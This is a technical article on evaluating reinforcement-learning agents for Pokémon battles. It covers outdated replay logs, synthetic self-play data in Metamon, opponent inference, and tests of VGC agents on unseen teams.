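The next step is to test whether a model trained on old games can still predict current players' moves. The developer trains one model on 10,000 games from the log, which ends in December 2025, and measures how often it predicts players' moves in later months. For each of those months, the developer also trains a control model on the last 10,000 games played before that month. The developer tests both models on the same games, using only players who appear in neither model's training data.

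| Test month | Trained on the log | Trained on recent games | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 43.8% | 44.2% | 0.4 |
| April 2026 | 43.4% | 44.0% | 0.6 |
| July 2026 | 42.2% | 42.9% | 0.7 |
| October 2026 | 42.9% | 44.1% | 1.2 |

The gap between the log model's accuracy and the control's measures how outdated the log is. The log model's accuracy, in the first column, would be misleading on its own. It falls by 1.6 points between January and July, but the control's falls by 1.3, so most of the drop happened because July's games were harder to predict. From July to October, the log model's accuracy rises but falls further behind the control's.

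The training sets have to be the same size because a model usually gets better with more data. If the log model trained on 200,000 games and the control on 10,000, the log's size could hide the effect of its age. Comparing a model trained on the whole log with one trained on the few recent games is still useful for deciding whether to keep the old games. If the first model is better, throwing them away would be a mistake, even though each one helps the model less than a recent game does.

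The average gap can be small even when the gap in a few positions is large, as in the chess example in the previous section. The developer should therefore report the gap separately for the first few turns and for the positions where step 2 or 3 showed changes.

If the gap is near zero, old games predict people's current moves about as well as recent games do, at least on average. A clear gap means that players' habits have changed in ways the log doesn't show, but it doesn't measure how many games the policy will lose as a result.

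### Why prediction accuracy can't replace win rate

The last step is necessary even if the policy predicts moves in recorded games well. The policy's own moves may lead to positions that aren't in the log, as the first section explained. Accuracy also counts every turn equally. In a battle of 50 turns, always getting the one decisive turn wrong lowers accuracy by only 2 points but can lose the game. And a policy that plays better than the people in the log should sometimes choose different moves, which also lowers its accuracy.

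Research on robots gives some evidence that prediction error can be a poor guide to performance. Robot policies often learn by imitating recorded human movements, and researchers can compare their prediction errors with their success on real tasks. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), the policy with the lowest error on held-out recordings performed worst on the robot. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) found in simulation that prediction error ranked policies almost perfectly when they differed only in how long they had trained, but nearly in reverse when they differed in the amount of training data. The paper's alternative measure, which concentrates on the critical parts of a task, picked the best policy in every group.

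*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) reports more favourable results. Policies with smaller errors in their predicted actions tended to succeed more often on real robots, and the researchers found this measure helpful for small design decisions. However, it couldn't reliably predict success rates, and validation loss, another common measure, had no significant correlation with success. Robots don't face opponents who look for their weaknesses, so prediction error is probably no more closely related to success in competitive games.

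*Off-policy evaluation* estimates a policy's results from a log of other people's decisions. In the basic method, each logged result is weighted by the probability that the new policy would choose the logged action, divided by the probability that the logged player would. The weight for a whole game is the product of these ratios over all its moves. A 50-move game therefore has a weight of about 9,100 if the policy is 1.2 times as likely as the human to choose each move, but about 0.00001 if it is 0.8 times as likely, so a few games can determine most of the estimate.

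Even a perfect estimate of this kind describes past games rather than current ones. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* that standard methods estimate how a policy would have done in the past and treat the result as a forecast. Their method gives more weight to past data that share a feature with the target date, such as the day of the week or the season, and uses a regression to estimate the remaining difference. This could help if, for example, the ladder changed in the same way during every annual tournament, but there is no earlier season from which to learn about a new strategy.

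Other recent work also finds that evaluation gets harder as the shift grows. *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (2026) proves a bound on the evaluation error that grows with the shift. In simulations with *OTROPE* (2026), a method for evaluating language models offline, the estimates needed more labelled examples to become stable when the shift was large.

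### Step 6: Play the current population

In the last step, the policy plays real opponents. A single overall win rate would say little, because of the ladder's matchmaking. The developer therefore sorts the results by the opponent's team and rating and uses the target shares from step 1 to combine them. This is *stratified evaluation*. In this example, the target is the whole rated pool rather than the opponents the ladder would choose:

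| Opponent | Share of target | Games | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established team, rated below 1500 | 30% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Established team, 1500 or above | 20% | 160 | 88 | 55% |
| Recent team, rated below 1500 | 25% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Recent team, 1500 or above | 25% | 150 | 60 | 40% |

The policy won 206 of 400 games, or 51.5%. Weighted by the target shares, its win rate is 57%, with a standard error of about 3 points. Half of the variance in this estimate comes from the first row, which has the fewest games and the largest share. More games in that row would help most, but players can't choose their opponents on the ladder. Ladder ratings are also unreliable when experts use new accounts, so the developer should check the usernames in the lower rows.

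The policy does 10 to 15 points worse against recent teams than against established ones. An outdated log could explain this, but recent teams may also be stronger. To separate the two explanations, the developer trains a second policy in the same way on an equal number of recent games, then enters both policies on the ladder during the same weeks with the same teams. Suppose the old policy wins 62% of games against established teams and 48% against recent ones, while the new policy wins 62% and 56%. Both do worse against recent teams, the new policy by 6 points and the old one by 14. The 8-point difference is the best estimate of how much the old log reduces the policy's win rate against recent teams.

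Each policy needs about 625 games against each kind of team, or 2,500 in total, for those 8 points to equal two standard errors. With 200 games per pairing, the standard error would be 7 points, and the developer couldn't tell whether the difference came from an outdated log or from chance.

Games against other agents are quicker to collect. Karten and colleagues rank the agents in their competition with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength $s$ and sets the chance that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ at $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. They fit the model to each agent's full history of games and estimate the uncertainty by resampling. Like the competition's other ratings, these strengths don't measure play against people, and one number per agent can't show that a policy is weak against a particular kind of team.

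A policy passes this step if it wins about as often against recent teams as the control policy does, and if each row has enough games to rule out a difference that matters. The log was good enough for this policy against these opponents, even if it failed every earlier step. If the policy fails, the rows show where it loses, and the results of steps 2 to 4 suggest whether the log has too few games of that kind or none. Reweighting may help if there are too few, but a missing strategy requires new games. Either result applies only to the weeks of the test, and a policy that people play repeatedly may do worse once they learn how it plays.

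## Metamon's unrealistic practice games: keeping synthetic opponents from being mistaken for real ones

New human games arrive too slowly to make much difference within a single research project, so Grigsby and colleagues also had their agents play one another and trained new policies on the results. These *synthetic* games are quick to produce and reach positions missing from the human replays, but they also add opponents that nobody will meet on the public ladder. A few million synthetic games can outnumber the human games several times over, and a policy trained on the mixture may then play against people as if they were programs. To prevent this, the researchers deliberately made the synthetic games less realistic.

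### Guessing the opponent from the first turns

On every turn, Metamon's Transformer (a neural network that processes sequences) takes in the whole battle so far, including both players' actions, and the policy chooses its next action from the Transformer's output. Metamon has no separate component for identifying opponents. Good guesses about the opponent's team and habits help it win, so training for reward also trains the network to make them. It can also learn to use a turn to reveal part of the opposing team, if the information is worth more than what it gives up by not using the turn another way.

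As the first section explained, such a guess starts from the mix of opponents in the training data, and synthetic games change that mix. Suppose the data contain several kinds of opponent, with $n_k$ games against kind $k$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of facing kind $k$ after a history $h$ is

$$p(k\mid h)=\frac{n_k\,p(h\mid k)}{\sum_j n_j\,p(h\mid j)}$$

The network doesn't calculate this explicitly, but if it fits its data well, it will act roughly as if it did.

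At the start of a battle, $h$ contains little more than the agent's own team and the opponent's lead. If human and synthetic opponents bring the same teams, $p(h\mid k)$ is the same for both, so the policy's initial probability that its opponent is synthetic depends only on the number of games of each kind. With two synthetic games for every human one, that probability is 67%.

If people switch out 60% of the time in some early position and synthetic opponents 20%, the policy will put the chance of a switch at 33%, even against people. The opponent's later moves will gradually correct this estimate, but by then the policy has already made its opening decisions.

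### When the data hide that there are two environments

A more basic problem arises when the data don't reveal that two kinds of opponent exist. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020), in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, call this problem *MDP ambiguity*. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal name for the one-player environment described in the first section. Grigsby and colleagues cite this paper when they state the assumption that past and present players are alike.

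Dorfman and colleagues study *offline meta-reinforcement learning*, in which one policy learns from the logs of many related tasks and then has to adapt quickly to a new one. The logs typically come from ordinary agents, each trained on its own task. In one of their examples, every task has a goal somewhere on a semicircle. The logged agents learned to go straight to their own goals. The new policy isn't given its goal's location, so it has to search along the semicircle, which none of the logged agents do.

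A corridor with a reward at one end illustrates the ambiguity. The reward is at the left end in environment L and at the right end in environment R. The agent trained in L always walks left, the agent trained in R always walks right, and each gets 1 point. Their logs also fit a single environment with a reward at *each* end. A learner that infers this will value walking left at 1 point, although it is worth only half a point on average if L and R are equally likely. No agent in the logs reaches an empty end, so the learner has no reason to turn around when it finds one.

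In the formal definition, two logs are ambiguous if one environment $E$ and two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ could have produced both of them:

$$D_L=D_{E,\pi}\quad\text{and}\quad D_R=D_{E,\pi'}$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of logged states, actions, rewards and next states. Even infinitely many games of the same kind would not let us distinguish the two explanations, because both predict exactly the same data.

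Dorfman and colleagues prove that this can be avoided if, for every pair of environments, the two logs share at least one *identifying* state and action, where the rewards or transitions differ. In the corridor, arriving at the left end is identifying, but it occurs only in the log from L.

If the environments differ only in their rewards, relabelling solves the problem. The researcher copies a walk to the left end recorded in L and replaces its rewards with those that R would have given. The copy shows the agent reaching the left end and getting nothing, which is what would have happened in R, because walking works the same way in both environments. The data now include walks to the left end both with and without a reward, so a learner can find the right strategy, which is to try one end and, if it is empty, go to the other.

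Relabelling doesn't work for opponents, because their choices affect the transitions. Suppose people would answer a certain risky attack by switching to a resistant teammate. The human players in the log know this, so they never use the attack. A synthetic agent uses it against a copy of itself, and the copy stays in and faints. Both sets of games are consistent with a single opponent who always stays in against the attack, so an agent trained on them may learn that the attack works against everyone. Relabelling the human games would require knowing how a person would have answered an attack that nobody made.

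When environments differ in their transitions, Dorfman and colleagues propose collecting data so that the situations that identify an environment occur in more than one environment. Researchers can do this with agents, but not with people who played in 2018. Exact ambiguity is probably rare in Metamon's data, because its many human players try most things between them, and wrong starting odds are the more likely problem.

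The general problem is still open. In *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) list MDP ambiguity among the field's main difficulties. They use the term more broadly, for any failure to distinguish tasks when the training tasks differ from the test tasks. Most of the methods they review train an encoder, a network that turns a stretch of play into a short list of numbers describing the task. Some train it to give different tasks dissimilar descriptions, which makes these methods sensitive to which examples are compared. A 2025 method called ER-TRL uses generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. Other methods require the description to predict the next state and reward, but often assume that descriptions follow a simple bell curve. Wang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a more flexible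 distribution, built from a chain of reversible transformations, and report faster adaptation on simulated robot tasks.

A better encoder can't recover a distinction that the data don't contain. These methods also have an advantage over Metamon on the ladder, because their agent receives a small dataset from a new task before acting in it, while Metamon has to identify its opponent during the battle. Grigsby and colleagues mention adding earlier battles between the same two players as a natural extension.

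### Making synthetic opponents unmistakable

Grigsby and colleagues describe two ways to add synthetic games. The first is to match the teams and opponents on the real ladder, which is difficult because nobody knows their true distribution. The second is to make the games "unambiguously" out-of-distribution, so different from human games that the policy won't treat one kind as the other. Their example is a synthetic team that leads with a rare Pokémon. When an opponent in a real battle later opens with an ordinary lead, nothing indicates to the policy that the opponent is synthetic.

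Metamon's researchers had many of their trained agents play one another on a private server. The agents used teams from the Variety Set, which has 1,000 computer-generated, deliberately diverse teams for each ruleset. The researchers hoped that these games would fill gaps left by the replay reconstruction and teach the policy more about the game's random events, without changing what it had learned about human teams and strategies.

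They trained a series of policies on the growing dataset, all with 200 million parameters. It started with the 950,000 sequences from human replays. SynRL-V0 added a million synthetic sequences from generations 1 and 3, and SynRL-V1 added another million from generations 2 and 4. From SynRL-V1 they then made two further policies, each with 2 million more synthetic sequences:

- The realistic branch (SynRL-V1+SelfPlay) added games between SynRL-V1 and recent versions of itself. The teams approximated those of top human players.
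- The unusual branch (SynRL-V1++) added games with Variety Set teams against a wider range of opponents, including policies that imitate humans.

Bayes' rule shows how differently the two branches should react to an ordinary lead. Suppose a certain lead occurs in 30% of human games, 30% of realistic synthetic games and 0.5% of unusual ones. (These percentages are invented, but the sizes of the datasets are real.) After seeing this lead, a policy that fits its training data should assign these probabilities to its opponent:

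| | Human | Realistic synthetic | Unusual synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic branch | 32% | 67% | 1% |
| Unusual branch | 93% | 0% | 7% |

The device works only if ordinary leads are rare in the synthetic games. If the lead occurred in 5% of the Variety Set games instead of 0.5%, the chance of a synthetic opponent in the unusual branch would be 41%.

Synthetic games can also prepare a policy for the wrong opponent. Suppose a rare Pokémon leads in 0.1% of human games and 1% of unusual synthetic ones. With 4 million synthetic sequences, about 98% of all sequences with that lead would be synthetic, so a person who leads with it would face a policy prepared for a program. This may still be better than having no synthetic games, because the human replays would contain only about 950 sequences with that lead.

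Even if the lead is a reliable sign, the network can use other clues. Its input includes its own team from the start, and in the synthetic games of the unusual branch that team is strange too. The history also includes its own moves. In the log, people mostly play people and agents play agents, so a network could learn to associate agent-like moves on its own side with an agent on the other side. On the ladder, its own moves are always agent-like. Grigsby and colleagues expected the policy's prediction to stay unchanged only in the first turns, before such evidence builds up.

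The data format could also reveal which games are synthetic. The researchers had to reconstruct the human games from replays, but the agents' own games come through the same live interface as real ladder battles. UT-Austin-RPL's repository for the project lists a remaining gap between the two formats as a known bug of the original version. Any remaining difference between live and reconstructed games would make a real battle look synthetic, regardless of the lead. Nobody has measured how much the policies rely on such differences.

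### Realistic and unusual games compared

Grigsby and colleagues built the realistic branch to find out whether their caution was necessary. Because the branch trained for 200,000 steps longer than SynRL-V1, they also trained a control for the same extra time on SynRL-V1's original data. Both then played 500 games against SynRL-V1 in each generation:

| Win rate against SynRL-V1 | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 |
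|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic branch | 63.6% | 59.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Control | 50.0% | 53.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |

Extra training time alone made almost no difference, so the realistic games caused most of the improvement. With 500 games per cell, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3 points. The gaps in generations 1, 3 and 4 are well beyond sampling error, but the 5.8-point gap in generation 2 is borderline.

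The improvement was inconsistent against people. The researchers write that replays make it clear that the model "believes it is playing SynRL-V1", meaning that it chose moves suited to SynRL-V1's habits even when its human opponents had different ones. The researchers then went back to SynRL-V1 and trained the unusual branch instead.

The win-loss records against people are:

| | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 | Overall win rate |
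|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynRL-V1 | 107–64 | 76–52 | 82–74 | 83–61 | 58% |
| Realistic branch | 65–38 | 51–30 | 80–71 | 64–56 | 57% |
| Unusual branch | 72–52 | 37–24 | 48–32 | 68–53 | 58% |

As with the replay-only policies, the ladder's matchmaking makes these records a poor measure of strength. Under the standard Elo formula, an agent rated 1600 should win 57% of its games against opponents rated 1550, and so should an agent rated 1700 against opponents rated 1650. But against an opponent rated 1500, the first agent should win 64% of its games and the second 76%. Grigsby and colleagues therefore rely on GXE and Glicko-1, which correct for the matchmaking.

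The corrected ratings are imprecise too. Winning 59% to 64% of games against SynRL-V1 corresponds to a lead of about 65 to 100 rating points. In generation 1, the researchers' best policy had a Glicko-1 rating of 1761 with a deviation of 35. The difference between two ratings that each have that deviation has a standard error of about 50 points. An improvement that carried over fully to human opponents could therefore have looked inconsistent by chance. The generation 1 tournament in which experts used new accounts also lowered the unusual branch's rating, so the two branches did not face equal conditions there.

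### Other explanations for the result

The comparison changed the teams and the opponents at the same time. A full experiment would have four versions:

| | Only SynRL-V1 as opponent | Varied opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic teams | Realistic branch | Not tested |
| Unusual teams | Not tested | Unusual branch |

If the problem is that the policy mistakes synthetic opponents for real ones, training with unusual teams should protect it even when SynRL-V1 is its only new opponent. But the realistic branch may instead have practised too much against one opponent and learned tricks that work only against it. In that case, training with realistic teams and varied opponents should work, while training with unusual teams and SynRL-V1 alone should not. Testing these two missing versions would distinguish between the explanations.

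The agent's own teams also changed. The realistic branch trained with teams modelled on top players' replays, and at least the first-generation matches against SynRL-V1 used the same collection. In matches against people, the policies used expert sample teams from forums. Some of the improvement may have disappeared because the branch had trained with different teams.

The realistic branch also improved against a key outside baseline, apparently the search program Foul Play. This is hard to explain by mistaken identity alone. If the branch had learned only how to beat SynRL-V1, it should not have done better against an unrelated program, unless the two opponents share weaknesses that people lack.

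The statement about what the model "believes" comes from watching replays. Grigsby and colleagues don't report a count of moves that suited SynRL-V1 but not a human, or a comparison with the other branch. Their observation deserves some weight because they know the game and their agents well, but a viewer who already suspects the explanation can easily find moves that fit it.

The success of their final policy, SynRL-V2, doesn't settle the matter either. It is the best in the paper by every measure, and UT-Austin-RPL list its GXE against people as 77%, 68%, 64% and 66% in the four generations. It trained on the unusual branch's data plus 50,000 recent human battles, but it also started from scratch and used a more accurate method for estimating how good a position is. UT-Austin-RPL later ran many of their agents against one another on a private server, where GXE measures only the chance of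 beating other agents in that group:

| GXE against other agents, with expert sample teams | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynRL-V1 | 43% | 39% | 42% | 46% |
| Unusual branch | 43% | 47% | 41% | 45% |
| SynRL-V2 | 50% | 59% | 55% | 55% |

The 2 million extra unusual games produced a clear improvement only in generation 2. The larger improvement came with SynRL-V2, which used the same synthetic games but a different training method. So the training method probably mattered more than the extra games, at least against other agents.

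### Later agents and the falling share of human games

Later Metamon agents trained on far more games between agents. The following figures count sequences, in millions:

| Agent | From human games | From games between agents | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-only policies | 0.95 | 0 | 100% |
| SynRL-V0 | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |
| SynRL-V1 | 0.95 | 2 | 32% |
| Both branches | 0.95 | 4 | 19% |
| SynRL-V2 | 1.05 | 4 | 21% |
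| Alakazam | 4 | 11 | 27% |
| Kakuna (December 2025) | 4 | 18 | 18% |

The true share of human games is even lower for Kakuna, because the team also sampled them less often in training to prioritize games between strong agents. UT-Austin-RPL now attribute almost all of Metamon's progress to large and diverse sets of games between agents. They say human replays may be best suited to a first stage of training, before the agent learns from its own games.

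The developers have also changed their view of realistic teams. Karten and colleagues, who include the original Metamon team, write that effective self-play needs "diverse, realistic teams that mirror human trends". Many different agents played the games used to train Alakazam and Kakuna, with teams drawn from various collections. This is close to the version of the experiment that was missing, one with realistic teams and varied opponents.

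Kakuna's GXE against people is 82%, 70%, 63% and 64% in generations 1 to 4. That is 5 points higher than SynRL-V2 in the first generation, 2 higher in the second, and 1 or 2 lower in the others. TaurosV0, a first-generation specialist from May 2026, reached 83%. The agents played at different times against different people, so the small differences mean little. But these agents don't do worse against people than SynRL-V2, as they would be expected to if realistic teams always led a policy to mistake people for programs. Their designs also differ in other ways. The developers reduced the agents' reliance on long-term memory, for example by showing them more of what the opponent has already revealed, so the network has less to infer from the history.

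The competition described by Karten and colleagues offers two more examples. PA-Agent, the first-generation winner, replaced all but 10% of its human data with games between its models. Its developers also tested candidate teams against more than 50 others and kept those that won over 60% of the time. The runner-up, 4thLesson, started from SynRL-V2 and added 1.3 to 1.4 million samples, most of them from games between 19 public Metamon agents and the rest from games between its own versions. All of these games used realistic teams built from recent replays. 4thLesson also changed two parts of the training method, so its result can't show how much the teams contributed.

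Neither result shows how these agents would do against people, because every opponent in the competition was a program. Thirteen of the 16 qualifying places across the two rulesets went to teams that built on the public Metamon agents. Many of the first-generation entries started from SynRL-V2, so a policy based on the assumption that every opponent was related to SynRL would often have been correct. PA-Agent's 80% GXE comes from the competition server, so it isn't comparable with the 82% that Kakuna scored against people.

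### A test based on swapping the lead

Grigsby and colleagues used the games as training data and made them unusual to protect what the policy had learned about people. Their results don't show whether a trained policy uses the lead to identify its opponent. The same idea could also serve as a test, closer in purpose to the hand-written episodes that researchers use in Overcooked. Grigsby and colleagues did not run the test proposed below, but the policies it needs are public.

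The test compares pairs of battles that differ only in the opponent's lead. The simplest version would record the policy's first action against an ordinary lead and against a rare one. But different Pokémon call for different moves, so a good player's choice would change too. A stricter version brings both battles to the same position first:

1. Choose a first-generation team for each side. The opponent's team includes Alakazam, an ordinary lead, as well as Snorlax and the rarely used Farfetch'd.
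2. In version A, the opponent leads with Alakazam, switches to Farfetch'd on the first turn and switches to Snorlax on the second.
3. In version B, the opponent leads with Farfetch'd, switches to Alakazam and then to Snorlax.
4. Make the policy's side carry out the same two switches in both versions, so that neither side takes damage.
5. On the third turn, record the probability that the policy gives to each action.

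First-generation Pokémon have no abilities that take effect on entry, so the two positions are now identical. The policy's current input is also the same, and the same three opposing Pokémon have appeared in both games, so only its memory of their order differs. The total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities, introduced in the previous section, measures how much the policy's choice has changed.

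The tester checks the procedure with a control swap, changing the order of the three opposing Pokémon that have not yet appeared. The policy can't see this order and it doesn't affect the battle, so the action probabilities should stay exactly the same. If they change, hidden information is reaching the policy or the test software has a bug.

Some response to the order of the leads can be correct. People who start with Farfetch'd may really play differently from people who start with Alakazam. A policy trained only on human replays can learn this difference, but it has never seen a synthetic opponent, so it provides a baseline. The tester should also swap two ordinary leads, such as Alakazam and Jynx, and average the results over many teams. The outcome might look like this (the numbers are invented):

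| Average distance | Two ordinary leads | Ordinary and rare lead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-only policy | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Realistic branch | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Unusual branch | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

In this example, the rare lead affects both branches much more than it affects the replay-only policy. This would suggest that the branches learned from the synthetic games to use the lead to infer the kind of opponent.

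The tester can't tell from the distance which opponent a policy is prepared for. To find out, the tester can select positions where SynRL-V1 and a human-imitating policy would probably make different moves, such as those where SynRL-V1 stays in and people switch. If Grigsby and colleagues are right, the realistic branch should choose actions that punish staying in after an ordinary lead. The unusual branch should seldom do this after an ordinary lead, but may do it after a rare one.

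The last measurement is the win rate. From the third turn on, the policy finishes both versions against the same human-imitating opponent, which receives an identical history in each. Everything else is equal, so a difference in win rate must come from the policy's memory of the lead or from chance. With about 2,200 games per version, a difference of 3 percentage points is two standard errors. If the policy changes its moves but wins equally often, the clue does no measurable harm against this opponent. If it wins more often in one version, its choices in the other are making it lose games.

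A human-imitating opponent is only a substitute for people, and it was trained on the same old log. The two opening switches are also unusual, so the policy might respond as if to an odd opponent in both versions, which would hide the effect of the lead. The tester could repeat the test with a single switch, straight from the lead to Snorlax. That opening is more natural, but it would reveal Alakazam in one version and Farfetch'd in the other, which could be a good reason for the policy's play to differ.

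## Pokémon doubles: testing a policy on teams it has never seen

Metamon plays single battles. The official tournaments, called the Video Game Championships (VGC), use double battles, with two Pokémon per side on the field. Each player brings six Pokémon and sees the opponent's six, then secretly picks four of their own to use and two of those to start. This gives each player 90 options before the first turn. On every turn, both players choose an action for each of their active Pokémon.

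No log of VGC games can contain more than a tiny fraction of the legal teams. Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, a benchmark for agents that play this format, estimated the number of teams by multiplying the choices that go into each Pokémon:

- four moves out of about 100, or 3.9 million combinations
- one of 3 abilities, 223 items, 2 genders and 19 Tera types (a type the Pokémon can switch to during the battle), or about 25,000 combinations
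- a way of distributing its stat points, or 5.2 billion combinations

The product is about $5.2\times10^{20}$ versions of each Pokémon. With six Pokémon from about 750 species, the number of teams is

$$\binom{750}{6}\times\left(5.2\times10^{20}\right)^6\approx 5\times10^{138}$$

which they round to $10^{139}$. Nearly all of these teams are bad, and nobody will ever play them. But even if one looks only at the six species and ignores everything else, there are about 240 trillion combinations. The benchmark's log of just over 700,000 games contains roughly 1.4 million teams at most, which is fewer than one in 100 million of those combinations. A policy for this format therefore has to play well with and against teams that it never trained on.

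### What open team sheets reveal

Recent VGC tournaments use *open team sheets*, which show each player the opponent's moves, items, abilities and Tera types before the battle. The sheets remove most of the guesswork needed in Metamon's old generations, both in playing and in reconstructing replays. For this reason, the conference version of *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses only games with open sheets. It describes the reconstructed states and actions as good approximations.

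Players still can't see the opponent's stat points, which two Pokémon the opponent has in reserve, or what the opponent will do this turn. Stat points can decide which Pokémon moves first and whether it survives an attack. But unknown items or moves can't explain why a policy plays badly against a new team, so the format is a fairly clean test of whether the policy can apply what it learned about individual Pokémon to new combinations.

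### More training teams, better play on new ones

Angliss and colleagues trained an imitation policy on the human games, without filtering by rating or result. They also trained agents by reinforcement learning in three ways:

- In self-play, the agent plays its current self.
- In *fictitious play*, it plays past versions of itself, all equally often.
- In *double oracle*, it also plays past versions, but a calculation based on their results against one another sets how often each one appears.

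The researchers started each method once from random weights and once from the imitation policy, which produced six agents. They repeated this with 1, 4, 16 and 64 training teams, where each larger set included the smaller ones. They ran the whole experiment five times with different teams and set aside 72 other teams for testing.

Agents that started from the imitation policy generally did better than those that started from random weights. For each number of teams, the researchers took the highest-ranked agent, which used double oracle for 16 teams and self-play for the others, and always started from imitation. These four agents then played one another, with 1,000 games per pairing. The table shows how often the agent with more training teams won:

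| Pairing (number of training teams) | On a team both had trained on | On the 72 unseen teams |
|---|---|---|
| 4 against 1 | 30.1% | 59.5% |
| 16 against 1 | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| 64 against 1 | 30.2% | 66.9% |
| 16 against 4 | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| 64 against 4 | 32.8% | 57.8% |
| 64 against 16 | 35.6% | 56.4% |

In every pairing, the agent trained on more teams lost with familiar teams and won with unseen ones. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so even the narrowest advantage, a 54.7% win rate, is probably not due to chance.

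Angliss and colleagues conclude that performance on any one team falls considerably as the number of training teams grows. However, the familiar-team test is harsh on agents trained on many teams. It uses only teams that all four agents trained on, and because the training sets are nested, each run has only one such team, which both players use. The one-team agent had practised only this matchup, while an agent that draws both sides' teams at random from 64 gets it in one practice game out of 4,096. The 64-team agent still won 30% of the time, as often as the four-team agent, so much of what it learned from other teams and from the human games must have carried over.

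Neither column shows how much worse an agent plays with a team it hasn't trained on. The 64-team agent beats the one-team agent on unseen teams, but both may play those teams much worse than familiar ones. Measuring that drop would require an opponent whose play doesn't depend on the training teams, such as one of the benchmark's scripted bots.

### A familiar team with an unfamiliar opponent

The researchers also trained *exploiters*, each optimized only to beat one fixed agent. An exploiter's best win rate is a lower bound on how often the strongest possible opponent would beat that agent. Exploiters that started from the imitation policy reached win rates of about 100% against all four agents. Those that started from random weights did nearly as well, except against the one-team agent, where their win rate was noticeably lower.

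Every exploiter trained with the single team from the one-team setting, which all four agents had already seen, so the agents lost because of how the exploiters played rather than because the team was unfamiliar. A policy can therefore do well on held-out teams and still lose nearly every game to an opponent that has found its weaknesses. The experiment doesn't show whether agents are easier to exploit when the team is also new to them.

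Games against three people showed the same result, but less strongly. The one-team agent beat an intermediate player 5–0, won two of five games against an advanced player and won at least one game against Aaron Traylor, a former regional champion. The players were asked to look for weaknesses over five consecutive games, and strong players could eventually adapt and beat the agent. Angliss and colleagues call these tests anecdotal.

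In the test on unseen teams, both players were agents that had first learned by imitating the same human games and then practised against themselves or their past versions. Because the opponents were familiar even though the teams were new, this test was easier than the ladder, where people also bring their own habits.

The test also changes both sides' teams at once, so a policy may do poorly because it plays its own new team badly or because it misjudges what the opponent's new team can do. On the ladder, the developer usually chooses the policy's team, so only the opponent's team has to be new. To separate these problems, a tester could run all four combinations of familiar and new teams for the policy and the opponent.

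### How new is a new team?

To check that the 72 test teams were different enough, Angliss and colleagues scored the similarity of teams from 0 to 1. The score counts shared species and compares each one's items, moves, abilities, Tera types and stats. Across the five runs, the similarity between seen and unseen teams averaged 0.51 to 0.56, with a minimum of 0.22 to 0.27 and a maximum of about 0.95.

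So in every run, at least one "unseen" team was nearly a copy of a training team. The researchers don't say whether the scores cover all pairs of teams or only each unseen team paired with its closest match. The minimum score suggests the closest match, because some of the thousands of pairs would likely have no Pokémon in common.

Training on human games may also have made the policy familiar with the test teams. The benchmark's tool collects successful teams from real tournaments, and people may well have used the same teams in the logged games. The researchers don't say that they removed such games before training the imitation policy. If they didn't, "unseen" means only that a team was absent from the reinforcement learning stage.

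Instead of sorting teams into seen and unseen, a tester could measure how far each one is from the nearest training team:

$$d(c)=1-\max_{c'\in C_{\text{train}}}\text{sim}(c,c')$$

Here $c$ is the test team, $C_{\text{train}}$ is the set of training teams and $\text{sim}$ is a similarity score like the one above. A distance of 0 means that the policy trained on exactly this team. The following invented example shows why the distance matters. One policy plays the same opponent with two different sets of 72 unseen teams:

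| Distance from nearest training team | Win rate | Teams in set X | Teams in set Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 60% | 36 | 12 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 52% | 24 | 24 |
| Above 0.5 | 40% | 12 | 36 |

Sets X and Y both contain only teams the policy has never seen, but it scores 54% on X and 47% on Y. The win rates by distance are more useful than either average, because a developer can weight them by how common each distance is among current players' teams.

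Distance could also help explain why agents with more training teams did better on new ones. Because each larger training set includes all the teams in the smaller ones, a test team's nearest training team can get closer or stay the same distance away, but never get farther. The 64-team agent may have learned more general skills, or it may have practised with more teams that closely resemble the test teams. Comparing the agents only on test teams that are about equally far from both training sets would help separate these explanations.

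Teams far from the training set may also be weak, which would lower the win rate whatever the policy had learned. Playing each pair of teams twice, with the sides swapped, gives both players the same teams and removes most of this effect. The similarity score is harder to fix, because changing one move can alter how a whole team plays while barely changing the score.

### PokaiTrainer on its own teams and other people's

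In *PokaiTrainer*, Yu (2026) tested a VGC agent with teams chosen by its opponents. The agent plays Pokémon Champions under Regulation M-B, a 2026 ruleset, with open team sheets. Yu first trained networks to imitate people in about 123,000 replays. The agent then improved by playing itself with 663 teams from VGCPastes, a public collection that players maintain.

PokaiTrainer searches before each decision, unlike the agents in VGC-Bench. A battle simulator calculates the likely outcomes of the players' possible actions, and the agent looks for a mix of actions that an opponent can't easily exploit. Searching should help with new teams, because the simulator applies the rules correctly to any combination of Pokémon. Without search, the policy network lost even to a simple search program.

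Between July and September 2026, the agent played people on the public ladder, using teams from the VGCPastes collection. It also accepted private challenges, in which users could give it a team of their own or let it play a "house" team.

| Setting and the agent's teams | Matches | Games | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder, 16 mostly mid-ranked teams | 89–61 | 193–161 | 55% |
| Ladder, teams rated highest in self-play | 80–62 | 172–155 | 53% |
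| Private, house teams | 18–13 | 18–13 | 58% |
| Private, users' teams | 39–13 | 80–43 | 65% |

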